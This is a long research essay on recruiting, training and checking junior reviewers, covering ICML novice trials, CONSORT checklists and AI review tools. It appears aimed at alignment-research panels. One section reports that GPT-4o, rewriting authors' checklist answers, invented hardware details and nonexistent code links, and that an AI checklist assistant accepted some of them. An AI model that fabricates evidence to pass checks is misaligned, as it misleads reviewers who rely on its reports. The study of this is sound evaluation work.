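Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) wrote to mailing lists at five leading US universities to recruit master's and early PhD students in machine learning for *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*. They promised a place among ICML's reviewers to anyone who wrote a strong trial review, and about 200 people volunteered. The team borrowed 19 unpublished manuscripts from colleagues, none of which had public reviews that a candidate could copy. Of the volunteers, 187 said which manuscripts they would like to review, and each received one. They had a month, including an extension, to write the review, and 134 finished.

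The team removed the candidates' numerical scores and judged only the written comments. For 14 of the manuscripts, the authors commented on the reviews of their work. Team members read the reviews of 17 manuscripts in their own areas, and an outside expert read the rest. The team invited the 52 candidates whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them, and all accepted.

The evaluators did not see the candidates' backgrounds, and the people they chose had similar records to the rest. Among those selected, 37% had reviewed before and 77% had published, compared with 36% and 72% of everyone who finished. Only 12% of those selected met ICML's usual requirements for volunteers (two papers at leading venues and experience of reviewing for one), so screening candidates by those requirements would have excluded most of the people who wrote the best trial reviews.

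At the conference itself, each novice reviewed about three papers. A senior researcher answered their questions, and the team sent them examples of tasks such as leading a discussion among reviewers. Many novices wrote about the authors instead of the paper in their first drafts, so the team asked them to correct this. The novices also received a few more reminders than other reviewers.

Stelmakh and colleagues compared the selected junior reviewers with ICML's 3,012 regular reviewers. The programme chairs had picked about two thirds of the regular reviewers for their experience, past performance or a meta-reviewer's recommendation (the "curated" group). The rest, mostly early-career researchers, had nominated themselves and met the usual requirements. Meta-reviewers rated each review as below expectations (1), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3), without knowing which group the reviewer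 belonged to.

| Measure | Selected novices | All regular reviewers | Curated | Self-nominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean review quality (1 to 3) | 2.26 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| Mean length in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 | 2,953 | 2,647 |
| Submitted at least one review on time | 92% | 81% | 79% | 84% |
| Took part in the discussion of a paper | 68% | 58% | 60% | 54% |
| Revised the review after the authors' reply | 61% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
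| Own rating of expertise (1 to 4) | 2.83 | 2.98 | 3.01 | 2.92 |
| Own rating of confidence (1 to 4) | 3.05 | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Mean score given to papers (1 to 6) | 3.34 | 3.25 | 3.21 | 3.35 |

The novices exceeded expectations about twice as often as the regular reviewers. They rated their own expertise lower than the regular reviewers rated theirs, but they were just as confident. This is another reason not to give more weight to raters who sound confident.

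The self-nominated reviewers received the lowest ratings, although they had the publications and experience that most of the novices lacked. They were also slightly more lenient than the curated group. Juniors chosen for their records therefore did a little worse than the more senior curated reviewers, while juniors chosen by a trial review and then mentored did better than the curated reviewers.

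### How far selection explains the result

Besides being well chosen, the novices had several advantages, including a lighter load. They reviewed 3.0 papers each on average, compared with 5.4 for the regular reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues reasonably consider this part of the treatment, so an organiser who gives selected juniors a full load can't count on the same quality.

The novices were also better matched to their papers than regular reviewers were. The organisers assigned the novices' papers by hand, and 99% of their assignments were papers they had asked for, compared with 88% for regular reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a paper's text and the reviewer's own work averaged 0.88 for novices and 0.77 for the others. Part of this may be because the novices had marked more papers they were willing to review.

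Nearly all the novices came from the same five universities, so their training there could explain some of the difference. The team therefore compared them with 305 regular reviewers from those universities, whose reviews averaged 2.11. When the team counted only papers that a novice had also reviewed, the gap was smaller, with novices at 2.26 and regular reviewers at 2.16, and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.43). But this comparison had only 32 reviews by regular reviewers, so it could have missed a real difference. On the same papers, novices clearly beat only the self-nominated group, and the evidence that they beat the curated group was borderline (p = 0.058).

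Even the stronger results are probably less certain than they look. The statistical test treated the novices' 111 rated reviews as independent, but at most 52 people wrote them. A few excellent reviewers who each wrote several reviews could have had a large influence on the results.

Another possible cause is that people try harder when they review for the first time. This could also explain why newcomers did slightly better at NeurIPS 2020, though Stelmakh and colleagues point out that the gap at ICML was considerably larger. The ICML novices also knew they were part of an experiment and may have worked harder for that reason. The study covered only one conference, so it cannot show whether they kept up the standard.

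ICML did not define "quality" for the meta-reviewers, who may have favored the novices' reviews because they were two thirds longer than the regular ones. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, padding reviews to nearly three times their length raised meta-reviewers' scores by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, or about 6.5% of its range. The novices' advantage at ICML was 0.18 points on a three-point scale, or 9% of its range, with a much smaller difference in length. Length therefore probably explains some of their advantage but not all of it.

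Every novice was both selected and mentored, so nobody knows how much each step contributed. Extra reminders could explain why more of them were on time, and asking them to fix faults in their drafts would have raised the ratings directly. Randomised trials of brief reviewer training at medical journals found little benefit, which suggests that selection mattered more, but those trials tested courses, not guidance on real reviews. A panel could measure the effect of mentoring by giving it to a random half of the juniors who pass its trial task. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* calls for a larger study that tests each component.

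Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that such reviewers can supplement experienced reviewers but not replace them. Their experiment could not have shown that replacement works, because each novice was added as a reviewer to a paper that already had three regular reviewers. They suggest that juniors check technical details such as proofs while seniors judge a paper's likely impact. For alignment research, the results are most relevant to experimental papers like those at ICML, and least relevant to proposals whose value depends on predictions about future systems.

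### Bias against rejected papers

The trial reviews also served as a second experiment, which the candidates did not know about. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether novices judge a paper more harshly after learning that another conference has rejected it. Each manuscript had a short checklist on its first page, and for a random half of the candidates, the checklist stated that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper.

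The analysis excludes one of the 134 reviewers, who had misread the instructions and rejected a paper in a single line for being too long. Reviewers who saw the notice scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Their ratings of the papers' quality fell the most, and their confidence did not change.

This is good evidence that novices can be biased in this way, but not that they are more biased than senior experts. The trial had no senior group, mainly because senior reviewers are hard to recruit for such experiments. Senior reviewers can be swayed too. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which medical school faculty reviewed grant applications and then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. Almost half changed their scores, and all but one of the changes were toward the invented score. Some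 may have been trying to reach a consensus, as grant reviewers normally do.

The notice may also have affected who became an ICML reviewer. The team selected 32 of the 68 candidates who had not seen it (47%) and 20 of the 65 who had (31%). That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Still, an organiser should give every candidate the same information about a paper and hide earlier decisions until each rater has submitted a rating.

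### Work-sample tests in alignment research

A trial review is a work-sample test, in which candidates do a small piece of the job. Alignment programmes already use such tests to choose researchers. The most detailed figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the unsigned analysis that also looked for a halo effect in mentors' ratings. It is not on MATS's own website, so its conclusions may not be the programme's official view, but it draws on individual application records that outsiders would not normally have. MATS's *Summer 2026* page confirms that the programme uses work tests in admissions.

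For the summer 2026 programme, MATS offered applicants for experimental research a test of "research taste", in which they evaluated a research direction in an imaginary scenario. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone MATS accepted for the following round, describes a test of about 90 minutes in which applicants proposed hypotheses about a fictional situation involving AI and decided which follow-ups to pursue first. The writer thought the test was meant to identify applicants who were overconfident or relied on irrelevant details.

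*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, one part of the analysis, compares applicants' results with mentors' decisions about whom to rank for a place:

| Result on the test | Applicants | Mean score | Ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
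| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Applicants whom mentors ranked scored higher on the test than applicants they did not rank in about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. An overall score that a language model gave to applicants' written materials did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so they seem to measure different things. Using both raised the figure to about 67%, though the MATS analysis could not rule out chance as the reason for the improvement. The first half of the test predicted rankings as well as the whole did, so a shorter version might be enough.

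The applicants flagged for misusing AI scored about as high as the honest applicants in the top category. MATS bans language models in applications unless a test explicitly allows them, but a ban is hard to enforce when people work at home. An organiser can supervise the test, or let candidates use the AI tools they would have on the panel and judge the combined result.

The larger problem is that the analysis measured which applicants mentors wanted, not whose research judgment later proved good. Mentors may also have seen the test results and relied on them, which could explain part of the relationship. A test can predict who is admitted without predicting who does well. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that a coding test MATS used earlier predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts but had almost no positive relationship with mentors' later ratings of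 the fellows. Those ratings exist only for people who were admitted, often with high scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

It is also unclear which later measure to trust. The MATS analysis compared mentors' ratings of fellows with reviewers' scores for the research plans those fellows wrote during the programme, and the correlations in three cohorts were only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. Some disagreement is natural because mentors see months of work while plan reviewers see one document, but a test that predicted one measure might fail to predict the other. Juniors have done this kind of scoring before, since *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that former fellows graded the plans that winter.

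Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS, relies much more on work samples. According to a comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, his admissions process depends heavily on a work task and has no interviews. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, he asks applicants to find a hypothesis about how a model works, gather evidence for and against it, and write up the result. Among 23 of his trainees who also went through MATS's central screening, 14 failed it, although mentors later ranked eight of those 14. According to the MATS analysis, some of those rankings may have come from Nanda himself, so they are not independent evidence that the central screening was wrong.

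All these tests measure whether someone can do or plan research. No published study has checked whether a work-sample test predicts how well people rate other researchers' alignment work. The ICML trial reviews come closest, because candidates did the same task they would later do at the conference.

### A procedure for a small panel

The trial task should resemble the panel's real work as closely as possible. If juniors will answer narrow questions about experiments on deception, candidates should answer the same kind of question about an unpublished experiment. The organiser should set a time limit and can let candidates choose from several topics, since familiarity with the subject helps. Finding manuscripts took much of the ICML team's time, but an open call may bring in enough of them. *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC* (2026) describes a training programme at a software engineering conference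 where authors volunteered 197 submissions for practice reviews, more than the organisers could use.

Two people should score each answer without seeing the candidate's name or CV. One can be the author of the work being reviewed, who is well placed to spot factual errors. The other should be independent, because authors favour reviews that recommend acceptance. In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, they scored such reviews 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. The scorers should count correct and important points, so that candidates gain nothing from simply writing more.

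ICML accepted 39% of the people who finished the trial, or 28% of those who received a manuscript. An organiser can use these rates to plan how many candidates to invite, but should accept exactly those who meet the standard. MATS's much lower acceptance rate, about 4–7%, is a poor guide because the programme has few places and selects people for research, not rating.

Mentoring need not take long. Mentoring all 52 novices at ICML took about half as much work as a meta-reviewer's job of overseeing roughly 20 papers. If that job takes 40 hours, mentoring took about 23 minutes per novice. Mentoring juniors to rate alignment proposals probably takes longer, since a mentor may have to explain why an assumption matters as well as how to write a fair report. Two hours per junior is a reasonable starting point for the first round, spent mostly on written comments on their first few ratings. MATS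 mentors meet each fellow for at least an hour a week over 10 to 12 weeks, but they are supervising a whole research project.

*Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) proposes an online course with example reviews and a final quiz. The course could replace some of the general instruction. A quiz can check whether someone knows what a good review contains, but the trial task is still needed to see whether they can write one.

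Giving each junior three items in the first round would match the load at ICML. The organiser can raise the limit for juniors whose work stays good. At first, a senior should rate the same items, and the juniors' ratings should not affect decisions. The software engineering conference MSR also introduced its junior reviewers gradually. It ran a shadow committee in 2021 and 2022, and *Blended PC Peer Review Model* reports that the programme's success led MSR to give juniors a part in real decisions from 2023. Parra and colleagues report that each MSR paper usually gets two regular reviewers and one junior.

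An organiser can estimate whether all this saves senior time once the juniors' ratings begin to replace senior ones:

senior hours saved = ratings × senior hours per rating − scoring hours − mentoring hours.

Suppose the organiser wants ten juniors. At ICML's rates, the organiser would need to send the trial task to about 36 people, of whom 26 would finish it. If two seniors spend 20 minutes each on every answer, scoring takes about 17 hours, and mentoring at two hours per junior takes another 20. If the ten juniors then produce 30 ratings that would each have taken a senior an hour and a half, the panel saves 45 − 17 − 20, or 8 hours of senior time. With the same juniors and half the mentoring, a second set of 30 ratings would save 35 hours. Time spent checking the juniors' work would reduce both figures, and a panel that disbanded after 20 ratings would use seven more hours of senior time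 than it saved.

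## Checklists and reporting guidelines for less experienced reviewers

A checklist can give every junior reviewer the same guidance, whereas a mentor can guide only a few at a time. Medical journals have the most experience with checklists. Since the 1990s, researchers have written reporting guidelines, which list the information a paper must contain for readers to understand what its authors did and found.

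The best-known guideline is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, where chance decides which treatment each patient gets. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the latest version, which has 30 items, in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They chose the items after a three-round survey of about 300 statisticians, clinicians, editors and others, followed by a meeting of 30 experts.

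With the CONSORT checklist, a reviewer can judge whether a trial compared similar groups of patients by looking for particular facts, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence and how they kept staff from knowing the next assignment. Staff shouldn't know the assignment because a doctor who knew that the next patient would get a placebo might hold back someone who was very ill. A medical student who has never run a trial can check whether the paper describes a safeguard such as sealed envelopes.

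### Novices with a CONSORT tool

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested 119 people who had never reviewed a trial, most of them physicians. Each person completed an online training module and then checked one manuscript, with a suggested limit of 30 minutes. The tool they used broke eight areas of CONSORT into specific details, and an area counted as incomplete if any detail was missing. The novices also checked whether the authors had switched the trial's primary outcome, the main result they had said in advance they would measure.

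The team compared the novices with the journals' own reviewers, who had already reported on the same manuscripts. Each manuscript had an average of 2.5 of these reviewers, and an area counted as flagged if any of them had raised a concern about it. Pairs of experts in combining trial results decided the correct answers.

On average, the novices classified 6.39 of the nine areas correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual reviewers. The novices flagged 84% of the inadequate areas (sensitivity), compared with 19% for the usual reviewers, but left only 63% of the adequate areas unflagged (specificity), compared with 80%.

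Someone who marked every area as adequate without reading the paper would have scored 5.46, better than the usual reviewers did. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.43 for the novices and about zero for the usual reviewers, so the novices were clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

The study shows that usual peer review often misses incomplete reporting and that trained novices can find much of it. It does not show that juniors are better than seniors at the task, because the usual reviewers had no tool, were not asked to check these areas, and had the rest of the paper to judge.

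The novices' accuracy depended heavily on the area:

| Area | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 95% |
| Generating the random sequence | 76% | 85% |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 77% |
| Blinding (who knew which treatment patients got) | 57% | 76% |
| Concealing the next assignment | 82% | 72% |
| Results for each outcome | 94% | 56% |
| Definitions of the outcomes | 95% | 43% |
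| Number of patients at each stage | 92% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 8% |

Novices did best on trial registration, where they mainly had to find a name and a number. On harms, they flagged 113 of the 119 papers as incomplete, although the experts considered only 71 incomplete. Many of these false alarms probably occurred because the tool's rule was to flag a paper for any missing detail, whereas the experts counted only omissions that would make a trial hard to use in a systematic review.

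A panel can still save senior time when its juniors make mistakes. At the rates in this study, a junior would flag about five of the nine areas in each paper, three of them real problems and two false alarms. A senior who checked only those areas would miss about 0.6 real problems per paper.

### Reminders and dedicated checkers

Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports of trials, but they may also attract more careful authors. Randomised experiments give better evidence, but most measured whether the final manuscript improved, so they could show a benefit only if a reviewer noticed an omission and the authors then fixed it.

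Simply suggesting a guideline to reviewers seems to achieve little. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned manuscripts at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* to have an extra reviewer with statistical expertise, a guideline sent to their usual reviewers, both, or neither. They scored the reporting in 115 manuscripts before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180. The statistical reviewer increased the improvement by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The guideline increased it by 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which could be chance. The journal did not ask reviewers whether they had used the guideline.

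The statistical reviewers with formal degrees in statistics were 33 years old on average, which suggests that the right training can matter more than a long career. But the trial did not compare younger and older statisticians, and some of the benefit may have come from having one more reader.

Reminders about specific items did no better in two larger trials. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested an email from journals that reminded reviewers of ten important items that authors often report poorly. One trial covered 243 published articles from seven journals. Articles whose reviewers got the email adequately reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% for the other articles. The second trial covered 178 published plans for future trials, and the figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it.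 Neither difference was statistically significant.

Results were better when one person's only job was to check. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, describes a 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica* in which a senior statistician wrote an additional review based on guidelines. Of the manuscripts that received this review, 43% improved, compared with 20% of the others. The main result was weaker, with an average gain of 0.25 points on a five-point scale (−0.05 to 0.54).

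The checker does not have to be senior. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a small trial at *BMJ Open* in which a PhD student, who had spent two years studying how authors follow guidelines, checked manuscripts for eight CONSORT items. He sent authors specific requests, with examples of good wording. After revision, the manuscripts he had checked reported an average of 7.01 items adequately, compared with 5.68 for the rest. The trial had only 24 manuscripts and one checker, and the team estimated final scores for six rejected manuscripts. The student spent an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, nearly three times the limit that Chauvin and colleagues suggested to their novices.

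The results differ partly because the trials tested different things. An emailed checklist adds work for an unpaid reviewer who is already judging the whole paper, and Speich and colleagues suggest that many reviewers may be unwilling to do more. They add that experts in a paper's subject don't necessarily know reporting guidelines better than its authors do. A dedicated checker has time to apply the checklist and can learn its items thoroughly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled both *Medicina Clínica* experiments and found no clear effect of checklists, but this average mixes a suggestion that reviewers could ignore with a check that someone carried out.

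The outcome measure matters too. Chauvin and colleagues counted the problems that reviewers found, while the other teams scored what authors did afterwards. In the 2011 trial, authors followed the guideline-based suggestions less closely than the ordinary ones, perhaps because some of the requested information had never been recorded. A panel that only rates research doesn't depend on authors to make changes, so Chauvin and colleagues' study is the closest guide to how well its juniors would do.

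Separating the jobs also protects the rest of the review. According to Blanco and colleagues, some journal editors worry that reviewers who have to check reporting will comment less on a paper's importance and novelty.

### Complete reports of weak research

The main danger of a checklist is that people mistake complete reporting for good research. For example, CONSORT requires authors to state who knew which treatment each patient received. A reviewer checking only this item would pass a trial in which everybody knew, as long as the paper said so, even though that knowledge may have biased the results. They would also fail a well-run trial whose authors forgot to include the statement, and wouldn't learn from either check whether the treatment is worthwhile.

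Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, make the same point about reporting guidelines in general. The 2011 *Medicina Clínica* trial rated only how the research was reported, so its 43% is the share of papers that became better written and doesn't show whether they became more reliable.

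Adding up the checklist answers makes the problem worse. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, acknowledges that a total score gives every item equal weight and that nobody has validated reporting checklists as measures of quality. A paper could score 14 out of 15 and fail only on the comparison its conclusion depends on.

### The NeurIPS checklist and its AI assistant

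Machine learning conferences use checklists mainly to prompt authors. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack a completed checklist. The 2024 version had 15 questions on topics such as limitations, experimental settings, error bars, computing resources and access to code. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that authors' answers would appear with accepted papers and that misleading answers can lead to rejection.

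NeurIPS only tells reviewers to "feel free" to use the checklist answers. Judging by the medical trials, this invitation probably has little effect.

Some of the questions go beyond reporting, such as whether the paper gives "a complete (and correct) proof" of each theoretical result. A junior reviewer can see whether there is a proof but may not be able to tell whether it is correct, so an organiser should ask about the two separately.

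In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that used GPT-4, then a leading language model, to check authors' checklist answers before submission. For each question, the model took the full paper, the author's answer and the justification as input, then wrote comments and marked the item as fine or in need of improvement. Authors volunteered to use it, and the conference's reviewers never saw the results.

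The assistant received 234 submissions, some of them repeats. It asked for improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions in every submission, and on 12 or more in over half. A long list of faults does little to identify weak papers if nearly every paper gets one. Among the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful, but they had expected more. In 52 written comments about problems, 20 authors complained that the assistant was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. It had asked one author for the experimental details of a thought experiment.

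The team also tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. After each of three attempts, GPT-4o received the assistant's feedback and revised its answers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The assistant accepted some answers in which GPT-4o had invented a description of the hardware or a web address for code that did not exist.

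GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a newer model still couldn't confirm that code exists if it lacked access to external links, as this assistant did. A junior reviewer can catch an invented web address by clicking on it. Authors who know the questions can also satisfy a human checker with well-worded answers, so the checker should look for evidence in the paper and code instead of relying on the authors' justifications.

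For 2026, NeurIPS designed an experiment that gives AI help to reviewers instead of authors. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to no AI help, open-ended help, or help with more structured guidance. Comparing the last two should show whether structure adds anything to free-form AI criticism.

### A draft checklist for alignment experiments

Alignment research has no equivalent of CONSORT, and one would be harder to write because alignment experiments vary more than clinical trials do. The draft checklist below is for papers that test a method or measure a behaviour in existing models. It adapts some of the NeurIPS questions, and nobody has tested it.

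| Question | Can a junior settle it? | What to do, or what stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Are the exact models, versions and settings stated? | Yes | Find the passage |
| Are the code and prompts available, and does the code run? | Yes | Open the links and run it |
| Do the numbers in the abstract match the results? | Yes | Compare them |
| Is it clear how many times the authors ran each experiment and what the error bars measure? | Yes | Find both facts |
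| Are there results for every test described in the methods? | Yes | Tick off each test |
| Is there a definition of the behaviour being measured? | Only looks settled | A clear definition may miss the behaviour that matters |
| Did the authors check automatic ratings against human ones? | Only looks settled | People and the AI grader may make the same mistake |
| Is there a comparison with another method? | Only looks settled | The other method may be a weak rival |
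| Did the authors test another explanation? | Only looks settled | A more likely explanation may remain |
| Did the authors repeat the result in a second model? | Only looks settled | Both models may differ from future systems in the same way |
| Is there a discussion of limitations? | Only looks settled | The most serious one may be missing |

Suppose a paper claims that extra training makes a model less likely to flatter its users. The paper compares the trained model with the original, so a junior could correctly answer "yes" to the question about comparisons. A senior might point out that telling the original model not to flatter people could work just as well, and the paper gives no reason to prefer the training.

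For the last six questions, juniors should therefore write down what they found instead of giving a verdict. "Compared only with the original model" is more useful to a senior than "yes". For every question, the junior should copy the relevant passage or note where they looked, so a senior can check the answer quickly.

The false alarms on harms suggest that each question should cover a single fact where possible. If a detail is missing, the junior reviewer should also note whether its absence would stop someone from repeating the experiment or interpreting the result, so that seniors can look at those cases first. Theoretical papers need a different list, and NeurIPS now has separate reviewing guidelines for theory, negative results and other types of contribution.

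Juniors also need practice with the checklist before their answers count. In Chauvin and colleagues' study, novices averaged only 60% on the training exercises, and everyone who finished the training could take part whatever their score. The team expects a minimum score would improve the results. An organiser could set this minimum using a few papers that seniors have already checked, and give extra practice on the questions juniors most often get wrong.

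## Giving reviewers AI critiques

A checklist has the same questions for every paper, whereas an AI system can comment on the particular paper under review. It can give feedback on the reviewer's draft, write a separate review that appears beside the human ones, or list criticisms for the reviewer to accept or reject one by one. Feedback on a draft can be useful even if the AI has little expertise in the subject, because the junior reviewer has already judged the paper, but with a list of criticisms, the junior has to notice when the AI is wrong.

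### Feedback on a reviewer's draft

For its 2025 conference, ICLR tested an AI tool that gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built it from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 language model, and described it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* The tool looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, but did not suggest new criticisms. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the aim was to improve discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or against a paper.

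The organisers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received some. Reviewers got the comments about an hour after submitting a review, and could ignore them or revise the review before the authors saw it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

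That 89% applies only to reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the suggestions. Among all reviewers who revised after feedback, reviews grew by 80 words on average, and the added length may have made them look better. The preference also doesn't show that the criticisms became more accurate. The tool rarely commented on misunderstandings, because its designers let it do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback seems to have changed how reviewers explained their opinions more than the opinions themselves.

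The ICML 2026 experiment by Kim, Deng and colleagues also found that limited AI help had little effect on review quality. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length halved that difference. A second comparison of reviews of the same paper under the two policies found no difference in quality. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that the experiment randomised the rules about assistance, not the use of AI to judge papers, so it cannot show what effect AI critiques would have.

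### An AI review beside the human ones

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting and gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then combined its notes into a draft, criticised the draft and wrote a final review without a score or recommendation. The system reviewed all the papers in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each.

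Authors and committee members sent 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. They rated how much they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. But they also scored 0.38 points higher for dwelling on minor issues and 0.22 higher for making technical errors of their own.

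Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found a problem a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed one a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. In written comments on the pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI was poor at judging novelty, significance and impact.

These are the opinions of people who chose to respond. An author may be impressed by a long list of technical errors without checking that they are all real, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

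Biswas and colleagues tested the system more directly on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one flaw inserted by a language model. The system caught 64% of the flaws, while a single prompt asking for a review caught 43%. The system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, which fits the complaints in the survey. The step that assessed significance had caught 53% of those flaws on its own, so the final review left out some problems the system had already found. An organiser could let raters consult the notes from each step, although many respondents already found the reviews too long.

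### Leniency in AI-assisted scores

AAAI had good reason to leave out scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It used vocabulary to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted texts above 15% as AI-assisted. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

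After adjusting for the papers' quality, Sharma and colleagues found that the apparent favouritism toward AI writing arose because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

They also had language models write entire reviews. The models' ratings were so close together that they did little to separate good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who used AI help were considerably less lenient than the models alone, so they apparently corrected some of the models' leniency. But as in Emi's analysis of ICLR reviews, people chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more lenient even without it.

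In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) imitated a lazy reviewer by using a single prompt to get reviews from five models. Across 11,000 reviews of 1,000 papers, the models' ratings were too positive and too confident. The models' reviews were longer than human ones but often missed weaknesses that human reviewers had noted.

A different prompt can make a model harsh instead. Sahu and colleagues' AI reviewer correctly predicted the conference's accept-or-reject decision for 70.6% of papers with neutral instructions, 53.6% when told to be critical, and 46.8% when told to be permissive. An AI system's score therefore depends partly on how the prompt is written. A panel should show its juniors the AI's criticisms, which they can check against the paper, but hide the AI's score.

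### Rating each criticism separately

Surveys and scores don't show whether a particular criticism is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend a total of 469 hours checking 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Half of the scientists were faculty members, and the rest were research scientists, postdocs and PhD students. The criticisms came from the journals' published reviews and from three AI models, which could also read the supplementary files, inspect the code and search the web.

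The scientists rated each criticism in three steps:

- **Correctness:** does the problem exist in the paper, and does the reviewer state it clearly?
- **Significance:** if the criticism is correct, is it not significant (0), marginally significant (1) or significant (2)?
- **Evidence:** if it scores at least 1 for significance, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism passed fully if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had sufficient evidence. For example, a correct complaint about a typo would fail at the second step, since fixing the typo would barely improve the paper. For each paper, a scientist also picked the best and worst human reviewers. The averages across papers were:

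| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Passed fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2 had a higher full-pass rate than that reviewer (p = 0.009), while the other two models' rates did not differ significantly from the reviewer's. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

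The comparison probably makes the AI reviewers look better than they are. They could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter test for the AI, but it may also have led the models to leave out minor points, which human reviewers had no reason to do. The top-rated humans' criticisms received 544 full passes, and GPT-5.2's received 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 to be at least as good as the best human 48.6% of the time. They could probably tell which criticisms came from AI, because those had a distinctive format of quotations followed by comments.

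### New criticisms and repeated ones

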